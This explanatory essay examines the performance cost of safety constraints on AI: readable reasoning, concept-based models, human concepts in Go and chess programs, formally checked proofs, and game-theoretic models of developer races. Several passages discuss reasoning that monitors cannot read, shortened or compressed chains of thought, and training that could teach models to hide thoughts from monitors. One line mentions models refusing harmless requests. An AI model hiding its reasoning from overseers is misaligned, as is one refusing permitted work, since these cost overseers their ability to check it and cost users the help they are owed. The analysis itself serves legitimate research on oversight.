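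Even comparing the matched models doesn't measure the cost of using only concepts that people endorse, because the leftover part of the sum can carry any information, like the side paths in concept models for images, and nobody chose the concepts that the model learned on its own. The layers that compute the concepts are also as hard to read as those in any other transformer. Guide Labs found that a larger share of each prediction passed through concepts in its larger models, but it describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

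A reduced need for safety training may offset some of the cost. People can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is running, without retraining it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents this as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

A model could also reason without writing anything down. Before it chooses a token, it computes a vector of thousands of numbers, and most of that information is lost when it writes the token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can convey at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A model that feeds the vector back into itself keeps much more information and doesn't spend time writing out its steps. In principle it could be more accurate, faster, or both, but people would have no text to read.

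Recurrent depth is a limited version of this, in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once. If a model with 80 layers used all of them twice, it could do 160 calculations in a row before producing the next token, with no extra parameters.

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. According to the report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the technique improved the model's performance but left less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of calculation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So at least one leading developer appears to use some recurrent depth, but its models still write out their harder reasoning.

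The gain from recurrent depth is hard to separate from other improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are different models, so recurrent depth could account for much of the difference or almost none of it.

### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

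OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's at most lengths of reasoning, even when nobody had given the model a reason to hide anything. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes empty. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed, though not in every test. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

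The UK AI Security Institute measured how much mathematics each model could do with no chain of thought by estimating the length of competition problem, in minutes, that it could solve half the time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed. People could generally understand it, but it contained more unclear phrases.

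When models had to write to solve hard problems, developers gave up little by keeping the reasoning readable. A model that can solve more of these problems without writing saves time and compute, and a developer that wants a full record has to give up some of that saving. OpenAI has already accepted some tradeoffs of this kind. It has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

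Customers also lose something, because OpenAI has hidden the full chain of thought from them since its first reasoning model. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that the main reason is to avoid pressure to train the chain of thought to look acceptable. Such training could teach a model to leave out thoughts that a monitor needs to see. Kirchner and colleagues had raised a similar concern about training the chain of thought directly, which was another reason they proposed writing the proof separately.

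Pachocki says OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring the chain of thought because models are better at controlling how they reason, can do more without writing their reasoning down, and now mix it with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise. Pachocki hopes that new training methods and monitors that read a network's internal activity will help, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress. If so, a developer that gives up readable reasoning to gain speed may later have to slow down because it can't tell whether its models are safe.

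## Systems that outperform experts, from Go in 2017 to mathematics in 2026

If a system that outperforms every expert relies on ideas that nobody has named, restricting it to familiar ideas could make it perform much worse. Board games have the longest record of such systems, because programs overtook the best players early and matches measure strength directly.

### Go with and without human games

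In 2017, the AI company DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from the rules alone and become stronger than all its predecessors. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of who will win. A search uses the network to explore possible continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays against itself using the search, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower

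$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server, using the human player's move in place of π. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games.

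| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of the winner, which its own table contradicts.)

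AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master gives a clearer idea of the gap. Master had the same network design, learning method and search, but it started from human games and used some handcrafted features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, were 5,185 and 4,858, a difference at which the stronger player would be expected to win about 87% of games. AlphaGo Zero's better-known 100–0 win was against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That result is harder to attribute to the use of human games because the older version also had a weaker network design.

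The 327-point gap does not measure how much strength a program loses by using human concepts. The handcrafted features may explain part of the gap, and training after the first stage could move Master away from human habits. A network that imitates people also copies their mistakes, which a program that used human concepts and a good search could avoid.

AlphaGo Zero also played more like people than its results suggest. Trained without human games, it chose the professional's move about half the time, only three to five percentage points less often than the network trained to imitate people. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, but later more often played variations that professionals hadn't known. Surprisingly, it learned ladders late in training, although human beginners study these long capturing sequences early.

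### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by the same kind of self-play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside its network. They tested 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others from Stockfish 8, a leading chess program that judged positions by rules people had written. For each concept, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activity, to predict the concept's value.

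Probes recovered many of the concepts at least partly from AlphaZero's network, and did much worse with an untrained one. Estimates of how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's judgement of a position settled close to the values people teach beginners.

AlphaZero didn't always match human concepts better as it got stronger. Its agreement with Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell. Most of the patterns researchers extracted from its later layers also remained unexplained. AlphaZero may have replaced the human idea of a threat with a better one, or stored the same idea in a form that probes based on weighted sums can't detect. Probes can also find information that the network never uses.

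A chess program can still play at a superhuman level using only human concepts. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on chess knowledge that experts had programmed and a very fast search. AlphaZero later reliably beat a newer generation of programs built the same way, so the human knowledge in them had left room for improvement.

### New chess concepts for grandmasters

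Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, and to teach them to people. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human positions. This difference of about 5% is rough evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack.

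To find individual concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, found by solving

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. The concept is therefore something that AlphaZero's plan increases more than the alternatives do. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, makes most of them zero.

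To filter the candidates, the researchers then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on positions that illustrate the concept, and checked whether it did better on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them too well. Fewer than two in 100 survived both filters.

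The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each player first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

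| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not due to chance, but it may not come entirely from the concepts, because studying AlphaZero's solutions could have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The researchers controlled for this when they taught the concepts to a network, by also training it on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

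In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into moving a pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster would have put it on e3 immediately. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is weak enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better. Without the pawn there, the same trade would lose for White. The grandmaster knew the individual ideas but had not seen them combined this way. He or she solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterward. Another player failed to learn a concept that puts space ahead of material, and rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn or piece.

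If people can learn a system's concepts, the set of features they endorse can grow, and the loss of accuracy from restricting the system to that set is partly temporary. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss is temporary. The filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and the best players in the world still missed more than half the puzzles. No one restricted AlphaZero to the concepts people had learned to measure how much weaker it became.

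Learning a concept from examples is easier than putting it into words. Schut and colleagues' method doesn't describe concepts in writing, and they note that a truly new concept may need a new term. A model that must keep its chain of thought readable would need that term before it could use the concept in its written reasoning.

### Proofs whose results people can check

In mathematics, people can accept a result without restricting how a system finds it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems that the model had solved or made progress on (Retraction Watch, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

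OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction entirely new. A requirement to use only constructions specialists already knew would have ruled out this proof.

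Lean checks only whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, not whether a person would have thought of the step or can see why it helps. Requiring a Lean proof therefore doesn't reduce the model's ability by restricting its methods, but it adds the work of writing the proof in Lean's language. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after release because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that can't survive a full check in Lean.

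People still have to check that the formal definitions and the theorem statement mean what they intended, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. If someone defines a type of object in a way that no object can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof that every object of that type has any given property, because there is no counterexample.

This works for tasks where people can specify success in advance and check for it reliably. A programmer can prove that software never reads memory it shouldn't, but can't prove that it does what a customer wants if nobody has written that down. In chess and Go, people usually can't prove that a move is best, but they can measure a program's strength over thousands of games, and a lost game does no harm.

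Medical diagnosis is harder to check this way. The correct diagnosis may become clear only after treatment, and accuracy on past cases is evidence only about similar patients. Networks that did well on ordinary tissue images, for example, did badly on degraded ones. A theorem, by contrast, holds for every case it covers. Sometimes people object to the method itself. A lender that uses race to predict who will repay a loan can't justify this by showing that the predictions are accurate.

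### Why the cost might stay small

Restricting a system to human concepts would reduce its accuracy only slightly if capable systems came to use those concepts anyway. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many will. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as compact summaries of the information needed for prediction, which a wide variety of thinking systems should converge on. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of what matters to someone across the room. Any person or machine that can't track every molecule has reason to use those same two quantities.

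*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden quantities. The first agent's quantity, A, accounts for everything the two sets have in common, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once A is known. The second agent's quantity, B, can be worked out from either set alone. For any fixed value of A, B can't vary, because it is determined by each of two independent sets, so B must be a function of A. The theorems hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

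The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions, since a thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the room. The queen sacrifice in the chess puzzle above is different, because it depends on a single pawn that nobody could infer from the rest of the board. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two players will share an idea that depends on such details.

The best evidence for the hypothesis in these cases comes from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, because they found many human ideas without training on any human games. Language models are weaker evidence. As Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out, they learn from vast amounts of human text, so they may have absorbed human concepts instead of arriving at them independently.

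Studies of whether networks converge with one another have had mixed results. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that more capable networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance similarity in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, larger networks still agreed more on which items are close neighbours, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove that trend, so the question remains open. Even if networks fully agreed with one another, they might not agree with people.

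### Why the cost might rise

Chris Olah, who led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks, expected networks' concepts to match human ones more closely as the networks got stronger, and then less closely. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah commented that the account was fairly accurate. On this view, weak networks use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. Stronger networks have clearer concepts, up to about human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become, in Hubinger's words, "quite alien".

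The main evidence for the first part was that better image classifiers seemed to have clearer concepts. In a later review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan considered this evidence weak because nobody knew in detail how the networks built those concepts. Later measurements also complicate it, because as classifiers have become more accurate, the parts of a picture they depend on have matched the parts people choose less well.

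When asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on this curve, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack. Olah hoped that people could still understand them with effort, and expected the effort to grow as systems became stronger. The accuracy cost would then rise gradually, as more of a system's useful concepts took people too long to learn.

Filan noted that Go players had learned a lot from watching programs play, but knew of no new Go knowledge gained by examining a program's internals. Schut and colleagues have since done something close to the latter in chess. Their results fit Olah's expectation fairly well, since the grandmasters learned some of the concepts but needed carefully chosen examples. AlphaZero's declining match with the human concept of threats also fits, though this is only one concept.

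Mathematics in 2026 gives less support to the idea that AI systems' concepts soon become too alien to follow. When OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, a committee of five outside experts accepted it within weeks. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests. The proof had eluded experts, but it built on ideas they already had. This may be because the model learned from human mathematics. A more direct test would be to limit a model to known techniques and count how many of the same theorems it could still prove.

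Hubinger doubted that understanding has to decline once systems pass human level. He suggested that the drop in Olah's curve comes from assuming an unaided human overseer, and that people with help from AI might keep up with more capable systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind had worked better than expected, but that much "starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

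## What competition does to a constraint that costs performance

When a constraint makes an AI system perform worse, the system's developer may lose sales to rivals. How much it loses depends on how much of the difference buyers notice and on whether rivals accept the same constraint.

### A market with two developers

The model below is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Two developers sell equally good systems at the same price, and each makes half of all sales. Each point of performance changes the log-odds of a sale by 0.1, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of one developer's sales divided by the other's.

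One developer then adopts a constraint that lowers its model's performance by 5 points. The developer's log-odds of winning a sale fall from 0 to −0.5, so it makes e^−0.5, or 0.61, sales for every sale its rival makes. Its share of sales drops from 50% to about 38%.

The constraint may also give buyers something they want, such as fewer harmful mistakes. If it costs k points and buyers value the benefit as much as b points, the developer's share is

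$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(k-b)}}$$

| Situation | Share of a constrained developer |
|---|---|
| Costs 5 points, no benefit to buyers | 37.8% |
| Costs 2 points, no benefit to buyers | 45.0% |
| Costs 5 points, benefit worth 5 | 50.0% |
| Costs 5 points, benefit worth 8 | 57.4% |
| A rule binds both developers | 50.0% |
| A rule binds both, but a third equal developer is exempt | 27.4% |

If a rule binds both developers, neither loses sales, but buyers get systems that are 5 points worse. In the last row, exempting one of three equal developers from the rule raises its market share from a third to 45.2%.

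The size of these effects depends on the figure of 0.1. If buyers cared half as much about performance, the developer with the 5-point constraint would get 44% of sales, compared with 18% if they cared three times as much.

### Races with a single winner

In this market, the developer with the weaker system still makes more than a third of the sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models a harsher contest in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins.

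Each of n teams has a random capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

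Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

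or full safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and a disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

A lower alignment tax has a similar effect. Halving the capability lost to each precaution is equivalent to doubling μ. With enmity at 1, this removes the risk for two teams but only cuts it from 80% to 60% for five.

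Better information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If the two teams in the first example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When capabilities are public, the leader can be careful without losing the race only if it is well ahead. Real developers publish benchmark scores, so they have some idea of how close their rivals are.

The results depend on the winner keeping the whole prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same model to show that firms can often gain by agreeing, before a clear leader emerges, to share the winnings. In the two-team example with enmity at 1, each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, because it has a 50% chance of winning and its AI then has a 50% chance of working. If the winner must give the loser a third of the prize, winning matters less, so both teams choose full safety and each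 can expect 0.5. A third is enough if the teams care only about the prize, but a team that dreads its rival's victory for other reasons would need a larger share.

### Why firms may race at a loss

The teams in that model have fixed capabilities and choose only how careful to be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely.

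When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Building AGI can be rational for a firm even if its expected payoff is negative, provided that a catastrophe would harm every firm. Suppose AGI is equally likely to succeed or to cause a catastrophe. Success is worth 10 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of −12. The winner's expected payoff is then −1 (half of 10 minus half of 12), and every other firm's is −6. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which gives a payoff of 0. But if some firm is going to build it, each firm would rather be first, because −1 is better than −6.

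Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the advantage of winning if every firm suffers the same loss. If each would lose 1,000, the winner expects −495 and a loser −500, so winning is still better by 5. Tan (2026) calls this the cancellation effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and derives it in a model where two players choose when to deploy. As the catastrophe gets worse, there are more situations in which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

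The cancellation holds only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys first. Suppose a more careful rival would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 50% to 40%. With a loss of 1,000, the less careful firm expects −400 if the rival deploys first and −495 if it deploys first itself, so it should let the rival go first. A firm that thinks it is the more careful one has an incentive to deploy first, and several firms may each think this about themselves.

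The timing of the decision to cooperate also matters. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players make this decision before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan instead assumes that the race has already started and that the rival will keep going.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes how restraint can spread in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down as well, which can leave every firm better off. This doesn't happen in the two-developer market, where the unconstrained developer gains sales. The researchers also use their model to explain why firms might ask for regulation. A common rule lets them spend more on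 safety without falling behind.

To survive competition, a commitment to a constraint that lowers performance has to be hard to withdraw. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development of new models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that pausing would help nobody if rivals continued.

Governments could also change the resources available to firms, but the models don't support a simple rule for doing so. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, among similar competitors, a higher price for compute improves safety only if extra compute raises performance faster than it raises safety. Subsidising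 a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes things worse.

### Taking compute from customers instead of research

In these races, safety slows a developer down because it uses resources that would otherwise go to capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds a third use of compute, serving customers. A lab can keep advancing at full speed if the compute it spends on safety would otherwise have served customers.

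Gan starts with a lab that spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Over 18 months, the lab goes from having an AI that automates coding to having one that outperforms top experts. A regulator limits how much customers may lose and doesn't allow any stage of progress to arrive more than 12 months late.

In the main example, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute serving them, so their share of compute can fall from 45% to 35.2% (√(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885). Safety research gets the difference, which raises its share to 14.8%.

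The regulator could take the same amount of compute from capability research. This delays each new capability, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for it, but it also means more time spent with each dangerous system. In the example, taking compute from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends.

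Compute can come from customers or from capability research, and the better source depends on how much of the compute freed by research can be used by customers. Gan scores each source by risk reduction per unit of lost service. Compute from customers scores 0.084. Compute from capability research scores 0.062 if customers can use all the compute that research frees, and 0.111 if they can use none of it. The two sources score the same if customers end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute.

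The lab's initial division of compute also matters. If capability research takes more than about 64% of it, cutting that research causes so little delay that it is the better source of compute, even when customers can use all the freed compute. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that labs like Anthropic should take the compute from capability research, although some of that 73% may have gone to other work.

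With the original 50–5–45 split, taking compute from customers and spending more of it early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate. Gan also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the danger ends once the lab reaches its goal.

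The most important assumption for competition is that there is only one lab. The 12-month limit represents a rival that might catch up, but customers have no other lab to switch to. If a real lab cut its customers' compute by more than a fifth, some would switch to a competitor, as in the two-developer market. A rule that covered every lab would avoid this.

### What developers have done about robustness

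Robust image classifiers are a useful test of these ideas because developers have known for years how to train them and roughly how much accuracy they lose. Few companies seem to use them, but lost accuracy is only one reason.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks or respond to them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. None knew of or used any ready-made defence, and only one had tested a model for weaknesses to such attacks. Many worked separately from their company's security team, and nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models.

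Several practitioners also lacked time or money. One thought an adequate defence against attacks would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another, who built forecasting models, said banks would not accept any loss of accuracy because it would cost them money, but a different practitioner thought customers would accept some loss if an attack could otherwise ruin the project.

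Most developers don't expect an attack on their AI systems. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that only 17.2% thought one likely or very likely in the next year, while 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Three practitioners described cases in which altered or unusual inputs had fooled a model, which is the problem adversarial training addresses. Two of those cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

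Those who dismissed such attacks most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the model's inputs, that the attack didn't apply to their product, or that nobody would have a reason to try. Organisations that had experienced or expected an attack had more defences. The count of defences included general measures such as documentation and incident response plans, so it doesn't show how common adversarial training was.

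Awareness of attacks may still depend on who builds the models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, but found no such link for a machine learning background. The sample is too small to support broad conclusions about the industry.

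Most of these developers never weighed robustness against accuracy, so we can infer little from their choices about how much accuracy they would give up. They saw almost no benefit to buyers from robustness, and in the two-developer market, a constraint with no benefit loses sales even if it lowers accuracy only slightly.

### What buyers have wanted

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that the leading labs need to stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which can be cheaper than the labs' own. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which adds pressure to keep improving their models.

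Some people consider open-weight models safer, so safety doesn't necessarily give the leading labs an advantage. A bank, for instance, might value keeping its data on its own computers, even if the model is easier to misuse. Mills gives no figures on how many buyers have switched or how they weighed safety against price.

Buyers have clearer reasons to want a constraint that makes a product easier to use. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, even though InstructGPT scored lower on some tests. If buyers in the two-developer market chose this way, the benefit would exceed the lost performance by about 17 points, since the log-odds of 85% are 1.73. The contractors weren't paying customers, and they judged answers to particular requests. But OpenAI later trained ChatGPT by a similar method, and it became far more popular than GPT-3, though its free and simple interface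 also helped.

Regulation can also create demand for a constraint. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. This makes a model whose decisions people can understand useful to a lender, and its competitors are under the same obligation. But lenders can instead use a more complex model and calculate an explanation afterward, which may leave out part of what the model used.

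### Reducing the tax or getting it paid

According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with an alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by improving types of AI that are already easy to align or by making existing types easier to align. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses several ways to reduce it.

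Many of the technical results come from attempts to reduce the performance loss. Extra data reduced the accuracy loss of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers to two or three points, but required more compute. Preventing safety updates from interfering with other skills restored much of language models' lost ability to follow instructions. In the two-developer market, reducing the loss from 5 points to 2 raises the constrained developer's share from 38% to 45%, even if buyers see no benefit.

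Work on improving systems that are already easy to understand has made less progress. Networks with most weights set to zero need so much extra compute that a developer relying on them for its main product would quickly fall behind its competitors. Guide Labs' language models lose much less performance, but people can only partly understand how they work.

If people have ruled out information that the system needs, reduction may not be enough, and somebody has to pay for the remaining loss.

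Getting developers to accept a constraint that lowers performance requires a way to check that they meet it. For image classifiers, a regulator could specify the perturbation size ε and a minimum robust accuracy. For language models, it could fix a safety target in advance, as Canale did. A rule that only required safety training would be much weaker, since such training made one reasoning model less accurate without making it safer.

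Competition also rewards developers who seem to meet a requirement without doing so. Suppose a rule requires an image classifier to base its predictions on named concepts. A developer could satisfy the wording with a model like the one that scored above 85% using terms from Roman law. That developer would keep nearly all the model's accuracy, while an honest rival with a limited list of concepts would lose some. To catch this, an inspector would have to test the model for leakage as well as read its list of concepts.

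Developers also pay some costs voluntarily, such as for the compute OpenAI uses to monitor GPT-6 Astra. Customers may hardly notice the monitoring, because it doesn't make the model's answers worse, but they are more likely to notice when a model refuses harmless requests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer safety measures that use more compute over those that interfere with customers' work.

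### When a constraint pays for itself

A constraint that prevents expensive failures arguably isn't a cost, but whether it helps the developer depends on who would have paid for those failures.

Suppose that each sale in the two-developer market brings in $1, that failures of an unconstrained system cost its developer an average of f dollars per sale, and that the 5-point constraint prevents all of these failures. If the rival is unconstrained, adopting the constraint reduces the developer's share from 50% to 37.8%, so it raises profit only if f is above about 0.25. If the rival is already constrained, dropping the constraint would raise the developer's share from 50% to 62.2%, so keeping it is more profitable only if f is above about 0.20.

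Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other, so neither has reason to adopt the constraint alone or to drop it once both have adopted it. A temporary rule or a credible promise could get both to adopt it, and they would then keep it.

If failures harm the buyer instead, the developer can still benefit by charging more or selling more, but only if buyers know which system fails less and in which conditions. The robust network for tissue images lost 12.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gained 20.9 on degraded ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it is the better choice for a hospital where more than 37% of images are degraded. A hospital that tested both networks only on ordinary images would choose the other one. Rare failures are even harder for buyers to judge, because a short trial probably won't include any.

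Neither the buyer nor the developer has much financial reason to prevent harm to other people. Governments can make developers liable for that harm, but full liability isn't always best. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a single developer deciding when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. The developer's incentives match society's when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its profit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm while receiving only a quarter of the benefit, it would be too cautious.

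With two developers, the right liability may not be enough to ensure proper testing, because whoever releases first gains a larger share of the market and so both may release too early. If testing reveals little and the two systems are likely to have the same faults, each developer may instead wait and let the other find out whether the technology is safe.

Liability is hardest to apply to the largest catastrophes. In Tan's two-player model, liability stops players from deploying at an expected loss only if it is at least as large as both players' losses combined. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to order payment. Tan argues that liability can still deter unsafe deployment, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a disaster that ends everything or a smaller one that the developer would have to pay for.
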